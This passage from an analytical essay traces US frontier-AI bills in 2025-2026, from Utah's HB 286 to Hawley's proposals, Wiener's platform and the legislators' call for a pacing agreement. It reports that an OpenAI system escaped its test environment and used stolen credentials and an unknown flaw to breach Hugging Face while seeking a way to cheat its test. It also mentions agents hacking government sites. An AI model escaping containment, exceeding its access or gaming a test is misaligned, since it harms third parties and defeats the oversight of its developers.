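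Fiefia went too far when he added that the bill "doesn't touch development". The bill would have let companies write their own safety plans but required them to carry those plans out, and a serious plan affects how a company builds and tests its models. Kirk Cullimore, the Republican majority leader of the state Senate, told the Deseret News that Utah's position had always been "a super light touch on the technology", and worried that HB 286 would influence how companies created future models.

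Other critics accused Fiefia of acting on fear. In KSL's *Deadly AI relationships with children?* (2026), Kevin Frazier, a fellow at Utah's Abundance Institute who had interviewed Wiener for Lawfare, objected to rules based on "speculative fears" and on the experiences of a few atypical users. In the same article, Fiefia described meeting parents whose children had become deeply attached to chatbots, and one parent whose child had been talked through suicide by a chatbot. "We cannot wait for the next tragedy to act," he said.

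Fiefia told the committee about Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT. He said that OpenAI, trying to keep up with a competitor, had rushed out the version Raine used. Raine's death was not speculative, and the child protection plan was relevant to it, but it gave no reason for the bill to cover catastrophic risk as well.

Dan McCay, the Republican state senator whose seat Fiefia was running for, made the accusation most directly. He told the Associated Press that fire, the wheel, cars and the internet "did not ruin society" and that he was "very skeptical of anyone trying to scare society into regulations". Cars are a poor example for his argument, since Didech also cited them, arguing that people came to trust cars because governments required safeguards.

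In the same report, AP's *Trump Wants to Stop States from Regulating AI* (2026), Fiefia said he had learned from his years at Google that technology companies "were worried about making money, not doing right for the human race". Like Bores, he could speak as an insider, though as a sales manager he would have learned more about how the company pursued revenue than about how dangerous its models were.

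### One sentence from Washington

On 12 February the White House sent Cullimore a one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), saying it was "categorically opposed" to "an unfixable bill that goes against the Administration's AI Agenda". According to Axios' *White House pressures Utah lawmaker to kill AI transparency bill* (2026), officials had spoken to Fiefia several times but offered no changes that would satisfy them.

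Newsom and Hochul had each named terms on which they would sign a bill, but the memo gave no reasons, so concessions could not help Fiefia. As Model Republic's *Utah's AI bill is everything David Sacks asked for* observes, HB 286 already followed the California model, and David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, had praised Hochul for moving New York's bill towards it. Sacks had also blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), but the memo did not accuse Fiefia of alarmism.

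Fiefia first replied politely that he hoped for "common ground". A Utah child-safety group allied with him was ruder, renting digital billboards in Salt Lake City that read "Hey, David Sacks. Stay away from our AI transparency bills," according to Axios' *Utah billboards call out David Sacks over AI bill* (2026). Fifty Republican state lawmakers wrote to Trump that such laws were "fully consistent with conservative principles", according to Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026).

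By April, Fiefia was arguing for states' rights. He told a dozen Republican activists that standing up for the states mattered most when a fellow Republican was in power, because that showed it was a matter of principle. "I agree with a lot of what Trump says on taxes," he said. "I disagree with him on this." This was a good reply to the White House, but he did not address whether the danger was real.

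By then the bill had failed. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) says it failed in the Senate, but Utah Public Radio's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026) reports that it never got a final vote in the House, where the majority leader moved to set it aside. The House speaker, Mike Schultz, said he could understand the administration's concerns about a state "telling the federal government around what to do on national security".

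Schultz objected to the part of the bill that Fiefia seldom talked about. A White House official said that the administration "fully supports child safety", so the story of Adam Raine did not answer the opposition. That same session Fiefia sponsored a second bill that dealt only with companion chatbots and children. Cabrera (2026), in *As White House blocks Utah AI bill*, reported that it had cleared the House while HB 286 sat on the floor. Fiefia's argument for both bills was much the same, but the second had no rules on catastrophic risk.

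### The donors behind a Utah bill

Fiefia also faced the charge that effective altruists were behind his bill. The Washington Examiner's *Organizations with strong ties to the Left influenced AI policy* reported that Encode AI gave his campaign $10,000 on 14 January, five days before he unveiled the bill. Encode and the Secure AI Project also paid for a poll showing that more than 90 per cent of Utah voters supported each part of the bill. The Secure AI Project's chief executive had spent seven years at Open Philanthropy, the funder that critics of SB 1047 had complained about. Fiefia did not respond to the newspaper's request for comment.

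*The AI Safety Racket*, in the hostile newsletter The Dossier, went further, calling the child-safety argument "mere window dressing" and pointing out that the bill covered only a few very large companies. This is unfair to the child protection plan, which would have been a real duty and which California's law lacks. But a chatbot built on a smaller model could harm a child just as badly, so child safety alone doesn't explain the bill's thresholds. The press release that introduced HB 286, Utah Policy's *Rep. Doug Fiefia introduces legislation to protect children and public*, mentioned "the most severe risks from advanced artificial intelligence", so Fiefia had not hidden that purpose, though he gave it little time in his speeches.

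Fiefia won his primary against McCay on 23 June, the day Bores lost, by 69.5 per cent to 30.5. Axios noted that he had criticised AI super PACs and "tech oligarch" money during the campaign, so he was confrontational too. His win does not necessarily mean that the accusation of scaremongering failed with Republican voters. He told The Salt Lake Tribune (*Utah voters have felt ignored for years*) that he won by listening, and that voters most often raised affordability, growth and protecting children online. McCay was also an incumbent in a year when Utah voters complained that legislators ignored them.

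### Hawley and the word "control"

Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, went much further than Fiefia. On 29 September 2025, the day Newsom signed SB 53, he and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. Developers of advanced AI would have to submit information about their systems to the Department of Energy. They could not deploy a model commercially until it met the bill's criteria, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). This requirement is close to the licensing that Wiener had rejected in 2024 when arguing that SB 1047 was modest.

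The department would also collect data on "adverse AI incidents", which according to FedScoop include loss of control, "scheming behavior", weaponisation by foreign adversaries, threats to infrastructure, and damage to civil liberties and labour markets. The sponsors' memo, quoted in Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (2025), put "loss-of-control scenarios" first. *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, welcomed the bill as a step towards preventing "catastrophic and existential risks".

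Hawley mentioned neither in his own statement that day. He said that Congress must not let "our national security, civil liberties, and labor protections" take second place to AI, and promised "common-sense testing and oversight". Wiener's public remarks in 2024 differed from his bill's text in a similar way, although he spoke about terrorists and Hawley spoke about workers.

Hawley's critics mostly called him a Luddite rather than a "doomer". A few weeks before he introduced the bill, he told a conservative conference that AI threatened the common man, and Pethokoukis (2025), in *Luddite's lament*, called the speech "an anti-AI screed". Hawley does not seem to have answered him directly. The closest thing to a reply is a June 2026 opinion article, *AI Will Control Us If We Do Not Control It*, in which Hawley wrote, "My call is not for us to be 'for' or 'against' AI."

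Despite its title, Hawley's article is about jobs, data centres and children, not machines that escape control. He said that the most dangerous frontier of AI was "your child's bedroom", and he too told the story of Adam Raine. On the "final stake", he quoted C. S. Lewis's warning about "the conquest of some men by other men". He feared that the owners of technology companies would take control. Axios' *Inside Josh Hawley's anti-AI strategy* (2026) had reported in January that he was betting on children's safety, job fears and rising costs to turn his party against Big Tech.

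Hawley's language changed after AI companies disclosed in the summer of 2026 that their models had hacked government websites and outside companies. In mid-September Trump wrote on social media that the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity was "a HOAX". The next day *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) published a letter in which Hawley and Blumenthal asked congressional leaders for a vote on their bill. They wrote that "rogue AI agent swarms" had "removed lingering doubts" about the havoc such systems could cause. The letter was the most open statement about loss of control that Hawley had signed, but it avoided the subject of the end of humanity.

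At a hearing he chaired on 30 September, Hawley described the same danger as a problem of faulty products. He called AI agents "a product" and said that if they "crash a hospital ER" or shut down a bank, the people who made them recklessly should pay. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reported that he was preparing a bill to make AI companies liable for reckless design. Hawley was now making liability, which Wiener had blamed for the failure of SB 1047, his main idea. Conservatives who distrust regulators may find lawsuits easier to accept than licensing.

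Hawley was willing to invite a witness whom opponents would call a doomer, Daniel Kokotajlo, whose AI Futures Project forecasts the arrival of superhuman AI. Most of the other Republicans on the panel talked about competing with China. Outside the panel, more than a dozen Republican lawmakers had told the news channel MS NOW that they took the risks of AI seriously, according to Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026). Blumenthal used the hearing to urge support for the evaluation bill, which still had no vote a year after its introduction.

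Hawley's GUARD Act, a bill on chatbots and children, had passed the Senate Judiciary Committee 22 to 0 in April, but it too was waiting for a vote by the full Senate. As in Utah, the bill that was only about children got further.

### Too few cases

| Sponsor | Answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Didech and Edly-Allen, Democrats, Illinois | The harms have begun; safeguards, not a ban; OpenAI and Anthropic agree | Law, with annual audits |
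| Fiefia, Republican, Utah | Child safety, a light touch, his years at Google, states' rights; later, attacks on AI money | Frontier bill died without a final House vote; he won a Senate seat |
| Hawley, Republican, US Senate | Jobs, children and power bills; from September 2026, rogue agents and liability | Evaluation bill still without a vote a year later |

With only two Republicans, the table can't establish the pattern it seems to show, that Democrats talk about weapons and cyberattacks and win while Republicans talk about children and lose. Hawley, one of the two, was talking about hacking by the end. The Illinois sponsors were hardly ever called doomers, so their success is weak evidence about how to answer the charge.

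White House opposition explains Fiefia's defeat better than his party or his choice of words does. The AP reported that the administration's resistance had also stalled AI bills in Louisiana and Missouri, both under Republican control. Republican legislatures had much more reason than Democratic governors to obey a one-sentence memo from Trump's staff.

The better-supported pattern is that arguments about children help bills about children but do little for the frontier rules beside them. The evidence for it still comes from only two sponsors in a single year, when the deaths of teenagers who had confided in chatbots were in the news. A bipartisan House bill, the FRONTIER Act, could write this distinction into law. According to Broadband Breakfast, it would stop states from imposing their own rules on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports, but would let them keep rules protecting minors.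 Its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, says in a published summary that stricter state laws would survive. If they do not, Illinois could lose the audits that its sponsors kept.

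## May to November 2026: Wiener's campaign and the sponsors' letter on pacing

Wiener hoped to be in Congress when it decided whether to override state laws like his. He was running for the San Francisco seat of Nancy Pelosi, who was retiring and had opposed SB 1047 in 2024. SB 53 took effect at the start of 2026. In February he recommended it as a national standard and, according to Route Fifty's *California senator dings 'ham handed' approach to AI preemption* (2026), called it a "transparency bill". Three months later he published a technology platform, writing that "transparency is not enough".

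### The May platform

Scott Wiener's campaign released a plan that builds on SB 53. The largest developers would still publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but they would report to a new federal regulator. They would also publish their complete "model specs", documents that explain how a company has trained its model to behave. They could black out trade secrets, but the regulator could read anything they blacked out.

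Wiener then asked for measures that SB 53 does not include. Developers would have to meet minimum safety standards, and independent third parties would check that they did. Companies that fell short would pay "steep fines", whereas SB 53 caps fines at $1 million. If a company broke the standards repeatedly and wilfully, a court could order it to stop development until it complied.

The independent checks would restore something Wiener gave up in September 2025, when he removed the audits from SB 53. The minimum standards would fix a larger weakness, because they would also bind a company whose own framework promised very little. But Wiener left the content of the standards open. Mission Local (2026), the San Francisco news site that first saw the platform, gives only one example, which is testing for dangerous capabilities. A duty to run a test is much weaker than the duty in SB 1047 to hold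 a model back when the test goes badly.

The court power in Wiener's platform is in one way stronger than anything in the final SB 1047. By August 2024 he had agreed that the state could fine a company only after harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The platform has no such condition, so a judge could halt a company's work even if nobody had been hurt. The power is weaker in another way, because a company that broke a standard only once would face a fine and could carry on, however bad the results.

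Wiener again left out three ideas he had rejected in 2024: licensing, automatic liability for catastrophic harm, and a new right for the public to sue. One of his rivals, Saikat Chakrabarti, a former software engineer on the left of the Democratic Party, wanted a federal agency to test models and license companies to train them. Under licensing, a company has to satisfy the government before it starts, whereas Wiener's court orders require the government to notice violations, sue, and prove that they were wilful. By then the model may have been in use for months, which is a serious drawback when the harm cannot be undone.

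The platform was partly a return to Wiener's earlier position. In February 2024 he had told Semafor that people could not simply trust the companies and that "you need to have a standard". In between, he had needed Newsom's signature on his bills, but he could publish a campaign platform without anyone's signature and without accepting amendments.

Wiener justified the tougher proposals with the same argument he had used for the mild ones. Every major lab had already promised to protect the public from catastrophe, he wrote, and it was time to put those promises into law. In 2024 this argument supported the view that SB 1047 asked for little. It works less well for a law that lets a judge stop a company's research, since no company had promised to accept that.

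His list of dangers had hardly changed either. He named mass casualties, attacks on critical infrastructure, and biological and chemical weapons. He did not mention extinction or loss of control, though in the same month Bores told journalists the chance of extinction was high enough to concern the federal government. Yet Mission Local reported that the San Franciscans who first interested Wiener in the subject, in 2023, had also worried that models might "go rogue" and crash financial markets or seize control of infrastructure. Wiener also wanted Washington to fund research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) "as aggressively as we fund the technology's development", which suggests he did not think the danger came mainly from criminals.

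### Five sponsors ask the companies to slow down

In July, news broke that an OpenAI system had escaped from its testing environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) summarised OpenAI's disclosure. The company had loosened the system's safeguards because the test was supposed to be isolated. The system found a way onto the internet without human direction, then used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw to get into Hugging Face's servers. It was looking for secret information that would let it cheat on the test.

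No terrorist or foreign government was involved. This was much closer to the clause on autonomous crime that Wiener had left out of his 2024 letters than to any example in them.

On 3 September the sponsors responded directly to the companies in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026). The five signers were Bores and Gounardes from New York, Didech and Edly-Allen from Illinois, and Wiener. KTVU reported only three, probably because Wiener's office named only Wiener, Bores and Didech at the start of its press release the next day.

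They called the recent behaviour of AI agents "a warning shot to us all" and wrote that if researchers could not stop models "going rogue", those models would endanger digital infrastructure and "the essential systems that keep our society running". Wiener had been describing the same harm since 2024, a failure of the power grid or the banks, but the attacker was now the AI system itself. In 2024 he had presented grid attacks to Lawfare's listeners as a tangible risk, in contrast to robots taking over. By September 2026 he was warning of a grid attack by an AI system that had escaped control. The five wrote of "catastrophe" throughout and never of extinction, although one of them was Bores.

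What they wanted was a Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework, or MAP Framework. It would work roughly like this:

1. All the frontier companies would negotiate a joint agreement on the pace of development.
2. Third parties would be able to verify independently that each company was keeping to it.
3. The companies would go on working together until progress on safety had "demonstrably surpassed" the pace of their race to build more capable systems.

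The second step matters most. Bores had argued in 2025 that a careful company loses customers to faster rivals. Such a company will slow down only if it can see its rivals slowing too, because it has no reason to take their word for it.

The sponsors did not define pacing, which might mean smaller training runs, longer tests before release, or a limit on computing power. They also did not say who would verify compliance, what the penalty would be, who would judge that safety had moved ahead, or how anyone would compare progress in alignment with the speed of a race. In his press release, Wiener set a lower bar than the letter did, asking for a slowdown only "until safety research catches up". He also claimed that the agreement "would require" the companies to act, but five state legislators could not require that.

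After the 2024 veto, Wiener had complained that nobody could enforce the companies' voluntary commitments, and the same objection could be made to the framework. The signers answered that they did not see the framework as a replacement for legislation and were asking for it because AI was advancing faster than governments could act. Their answer is reasonable for a stopgap, and independent checks would make the framework better than the earlier commitments.

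They also wrote that coordinated pacing was "likely the only" kind of mechanism capable of preventing a catastrophe, though the same letter called the three safety laws they had sponsored the strongest in the country. Two of those laws, New York's and Illinois's, would not take effect until January. California's was in force, but it may well not have required a report of the event at Hugging Face that had alarmed the sponsors. Its duty to report a loss of control probably did not apply, because nobody seems to have been hurt. Its clause on deceptive models might have applied, if the deception clearly made a catastrophe more likely.

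### The replies

No company seems to have answered the letter, but within a fortnight several company leaders were calling for something similar. Huamani and Chan (2026) reported in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that by mid-September Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had all said that AI development needed to slow down.

The sponsors can't take much credit for this consensus, which Huamani and Chan traced to Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who resigned on 8 September and accused both his employer and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". The idea of pacing had also come from inside the companies. In July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI labs, including Amodei, signed the statement "Pacing the Frontier", according to Fortune (2026). They asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary. Five weeks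 later the legislators asked the companies to start one themselves, because government was too slow.

Amodei's proposal of 12 September showed why neither the AI companies nor the bills' sponsors could easily slow AI development alone. According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, he wanted outside evaluators, much as the sponsors did, but he also wanted an antitrust waiver. Competitors who agree to hold back their products risk breaking competition law, even if their reasons are good. The sponsors did not mention this problem, and a state legislator cannot waive federal law.

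David Sacks, who had by then left his post as Trump's AI adviser, told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down if they liked and to stop asking for anything in return. Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that he opposed an approval regime and thought product liability should discipline the companies. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected any pause: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Both men were answering the labs, but Bessent's objection also applies to the MAP Framework. The sponsors addressed "all frontier AI laboratories", which nominally includes Chinese ones, but proposed no way to get them to join. A pact among American companies alone would be safe only while their lead lasted.

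The closest equivalent to the "doomer" label came from the left. Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, asked why anyone should panic when existing laws would do. They suggested that the real reason for a slowdown might be money, since OpenAI and Anthropic were spending it very fast. Calling people hysterical is much the same accusation as calling them doomers, and the point about money revives the charge that fear of AI serves big companies. Dayen was no friend of the industry and had reported critically on Hochul's rewriting of the RAISE Act. Their suspicion is plausible for chief executives, who might welcome a truce that saves them billions, but it doesn't explain why a researcher would resign over the danger. The article was aimed at Democrats in Congress, and nobody prominent seems to have called the five signers doomers.

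Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly supported Coxon and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Dean Ball's change of tone was more surprising. In 2024 he traced SB 1047 to effective altruist donors and ridiculed the idea of an AI that rapidly improves itself. By September 2026 he was OpenAI's head of strategic futures and was describing AI agents that might earn money, buy their own computing power and spread beyond human control. "A genuine loss of control event is entirely possible if we do not act," he wrote.

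Bores was skeptical of the companies' change of position. He posted that technology companies had a long history of "messaging one thing" while paying lobbyists to do the opposite, and pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat mandatory audits in states including Massachusetts. In response to the general criticism, OpenAI said it was working on safeguards that governments had yet to require, such as a formal policy for reporting serious incidents publicly. Its record was mixed, since it had supported the Illinois law, including the audit requirement. Still, its opposition to mandatory audits elsewhere makes it a doubtful partner for a pact that depends on outside verification.

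Advocacy groups went further than the sponsors in describing the danger. On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026) and other organisations wrote to the leaders of the US Senate that advanced AI posed "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity". The sponsors' own letter, two weeks earlier, had avoided the word "existential". The groups asked for binding government standards and compulsory independent audits. The signatories included the Center for AI Safety's advocacy arm, Consumer Reports, the Institute for Family Studies and Economic Security Project Action, which had backed SB 1047 in 2024 for reasons to do with market power. Wiener had once had to explain that existential risk was not the focus of his bill, whatever his supporters thought, but now a consumer group was willing to sign a letter about it.

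### Wiener's election

On 3 November Wiener won Pelosi's seat against Connie Chan, a member of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors. Chan conceded the next day, when Wiener led by 55.5 per cent to 44.5 (Zhou and Rivano Barros 2026, *Scott Wiener wins S.F. congressional race after Connie Chan concedes*). Both candidates were Democrats, and Pelosi had endorsed Chan.

AI came up more in this race than in most. NOTUS had predicted this at the start in *The Race to Replace Nancy Pelosi Could Be All About Tech Regulation*, and Coxon's resignation made AI a topic in door-to-door canvassing. Pho (2026) reported in *Scott Wiener and Connie Chan both want to rein in AI* that canvassers who had once been asked only general questions about AI were studying to answer harder ones.

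But Chan also wanted regulation. In the spring she had doubted that the technology was as sophisticated as people claimed and wondered whether it was a bubble. She supported a moratorium on new data centres, which Wiener opposed. Voters who disliked AI companies could have chosen either candidate, and voters who thought the fears exaggerated might have preferred Chan for her scepticism or Wiener for his position on data centres. Wiener was also one of the best-known legislators in California for his work on housing. His 11-point lead is therefore very weak evidence of how voters judged his answers to the doomer charge, which Chan does not seem to have made.

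The AI money on record supported Wiener. Newsroom America's *Wiener, elected to Pelosi's San Francisco seat, vows quick push* (2026), which summarises an interview in MIT Technology Review, reports that his campaign received more than $3 million from Public First Action, the nonprofit part-funded by Anthropic that had also backed Bores. Federal limits rule out a gift of that size to a candidate, so the group presumably spent the money independently. The article mentions no spending against Wiener by Leading the Future. If the network did stay out, he never faced the attack that Bores did, and his victory is no evidence that a sponsor can survive one.

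Wiener's opponents used the money against him. According to New India Abroad, Chakrabarti said while he was still in the race that the AI companies wanted to defeat him because they could not control him, and that Wiener would go on working for AI lobbyists. After the election, according to Newsroom America, Wiener replied that Public First Action had backed him for his record as the first American legislator to get AI rules passed. This explains why a group that favours regulation would choose him, but not why an AI company would pay for it. What he said next is better evidence of his independence.

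### "The definition of loss of control"

Hours after the race was called, Wiener told MIT Technology Review that a new METR report was "very concerning". Many people had read the report as evidence that Anthropic had achieved recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system contributes meaningfully to its own advancement. "We need to slow this down," he said, and warned that society could "sleepwalk into a disaster". He supported a strong federal regulator, testing, audits and a "kill switch" requirement. SB 1047 had included a kill switch requirement, but SB 53 and his May platform had not. Anthropic was a major funder of the group that had backed his campaign.

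Wiener went further at an event in San Francisco on 3 December. Lotz (2026) reported in *Rep-elect Wiener urges "very strong action" on AI in new Congress* that he wanted Congress to act within its first 100 days because "we are running out of time". He called self-improving AI "the definition of loss of control" and wanted to block it until strong guardrails existed, if they ever did. He also wanted to cap the computing power companies devote to research, development and training, so that more would go to consumer products and safety research.

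In May 2024 Wiener had reassured developers that SB 1047 would not ban the training of any model, but in December 2026 he was proposing to stop one kind of AI development, possibly for good. He was also now giving loss of control as the reason to legislate, where before he had left it to the detailed provisions of his bills. He still did not mention extinction in the remarks Lotz reported.

Neither proposal is easy to write into law. OpenAI had announced in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", and an AI system that finds a bug in the code used to train its successor has already contributed to its own advancement in some sense. A ban that covered this would immediately stop work at every frontier company. If the ban covered only systems that improve themselves with no human involvement, a company could easily evade it by having one engineer approve the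 changes. Wiener did not tell his audience where between these two bans he would draw the line.
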